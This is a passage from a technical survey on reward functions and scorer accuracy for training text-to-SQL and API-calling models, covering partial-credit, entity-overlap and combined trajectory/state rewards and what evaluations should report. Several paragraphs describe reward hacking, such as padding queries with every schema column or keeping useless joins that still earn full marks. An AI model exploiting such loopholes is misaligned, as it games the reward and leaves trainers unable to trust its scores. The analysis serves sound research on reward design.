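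Several training methods give partial credit, but a correct query that the scorer rejects still gets the same small reward as a wrong query that runs. According to Dave and colleagues, Arctic-Text2SQL-R1 gives 1 for a matching result, 0.1 for a query that runs but returns something else, and 0 otherwise. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) gives 0.2 instead of 0.1.

*ReEx-SQL* (2025) adds a reward for overlap with the reference:

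$$R_{\text{entity}} = \frac{|\text{tables and columns in both queries}|}{|\text{tables and columns in the reference}|}$$

Suppose the question is how many authors have a book, and the reference joins `author` to `book` on `author.id` and `book.author_id`. A query that counts the distinct values of `book.author_id` is also correct, but it scores 0.5 because it uses only two of the reference's four elements. A query that mentions every table and column in the schema would score 1, because the formula doesn't penalise extra elements.

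If a loose check like this one accepts some kind of wrong answer, training makes that answer more common. The specificity measured before training may then be too high for the trained model, so the labelled sample has to include the new model's outputs. *Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) lists this kind of reward hacking among the risks of training on query results.

*Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses errors that leave the result unchanged. If a model joins an unnecessary table and still gets the right count, an execution reward gives it full marks, so nothing in training systematically discourages the join. A query with the right structure that filters for `'Female'` where the data has `'F'` gets 0, the same as a query that is wrong throughout. The paper simulates training with two kinds of error. Filter errors, which usually changed the result, fell from 30%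 of queries to 0.4% after 2,000 steps, while join errors that never changed the result stayed at 20%. The simulation adjusts two probabilities instead of training a language model, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect is in practice. Some of these joins are merely untidy, but a missing price condition that happens not to matter on the training data would also get full marks.

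In *DualSQL*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2026) made the reward more accurate by replacing BIRD's comparison with one that counts duplicate rows, tries different column orders, and checks row order only if the reference has `ORDER BY`. They also set aside 466 training questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed in all 32 attempts. After reading these, they corrected the annotations of 384 and returned them to the training set. Roughly four in five of the questions that had looked too hard were evidently faulty, and without the corrections, the reward would have penalized correct answers to them.

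Simple execution rewards have still produced strong results. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025), which avoids complex rewards, reports 71.83% on BIRD with a 32-billion-parameter model, the top score on the leaderboard at the time. But BIRD's test compares results in much the same way as the reward, so part of the gain could come from learning the annotators' conventions. An independent scorer would help separate that part from improvement in writing correct SQL.

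### EnvFactory's combined reward

For sequences of API calls, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, a system that generates simulated tools and training tasks, combine two of the checks from the previous section:

$$R = \alpha\,R_{\text{traj}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{state}} - \gamma\,P_{\text{length}}$$

$R_{\text{traj}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the calls match the reference trajectory. $R_{\text{state}}$ compares the final states, and $P_{\text{length}}$ penalises unnecessarily long sequences. The weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance among these terms. The score includes both comparisons because neither is enough to determine correctness. Even the value of a `limit` argument can differ between two correct runs.

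The formula is easier to judge with numbers. Let $\alpha = 0.5$, leave out the length penalty, and take $R_{\text{traj}}$ as the share of the reference's calls that the run contains:

| Run | $R_{\text{traj}}$ | $R_{\text{state}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reference for Okafor's flight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Finds the flight with another search tool | 5/6 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Books both 12 May and 13 May | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
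| Does nothing when the user only wants information | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The trajectory score alone would give the double booking full marks, and the state score alone would do the same for the run that does nothing. Combining the two scores halves both rewards. The combined score is still slightly higher for copying the reference than for taking an equally good route. To reduce this bias, EnvFactory removes redundant calls from its references and marks the arguments whose values don't affect correctness.

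Xu and colleagues tried five values of $\alpha$ and tested the trained models on BFCL. Accuracy peaked at 41.38% with $\alpha = 0.5$ and was lower at both extremes. This supports mixing the two signals, but it is one experiment on one benchmark, and the best weight may differ for tasks that can be solved correctly in more ways.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a score only if the report states how the scorer reached it. For the example in this section, the details might look like this:

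| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Comparison rule | Any row order unless the question asks for sorting; duplicates count; one extra column allowed; tolerance of one part in a million |
| References | One to four per question, 1.6 on average |
| Judge | Model name, release month and prompt version; decided 24% of verdicts |
| Unscored outputs | 6, because of unreadable judge replies |
| Labelled sample | 100 accepted and 100 rejected outputs, two blind labellers |
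| Error rates for this system | Sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 55% measured, 77% estimated from the labels (72% to 82%) |

Fiedler adds that a report should state whether the systems share one set of error rates or each has its own, and which sources of randomness the interval covers. If $s+t-1$ is low or differs a lot between systems, the report should make a weaker claim rather than switch to whichever formula gives the best result.

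*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, is a good example, from another field, of measuring a scorer's errors. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two review comments were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study's intervals include the uncertainty in both rates. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two comments written by people, and the study explicitly assumes the same error rates for such pairs.

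AuditKIT, Arora and colleagues' library, gives each run a fingerprint, a code calculated from the model, data, metrics and settings. A changed fingerprint means that something in the set-up is different, but two runs with the same fingerprint can still give different results. Crayton advises starting a new validation whenever the prompt, judge, mix of systems or labelling process changes, and keeping the old records alongside it.
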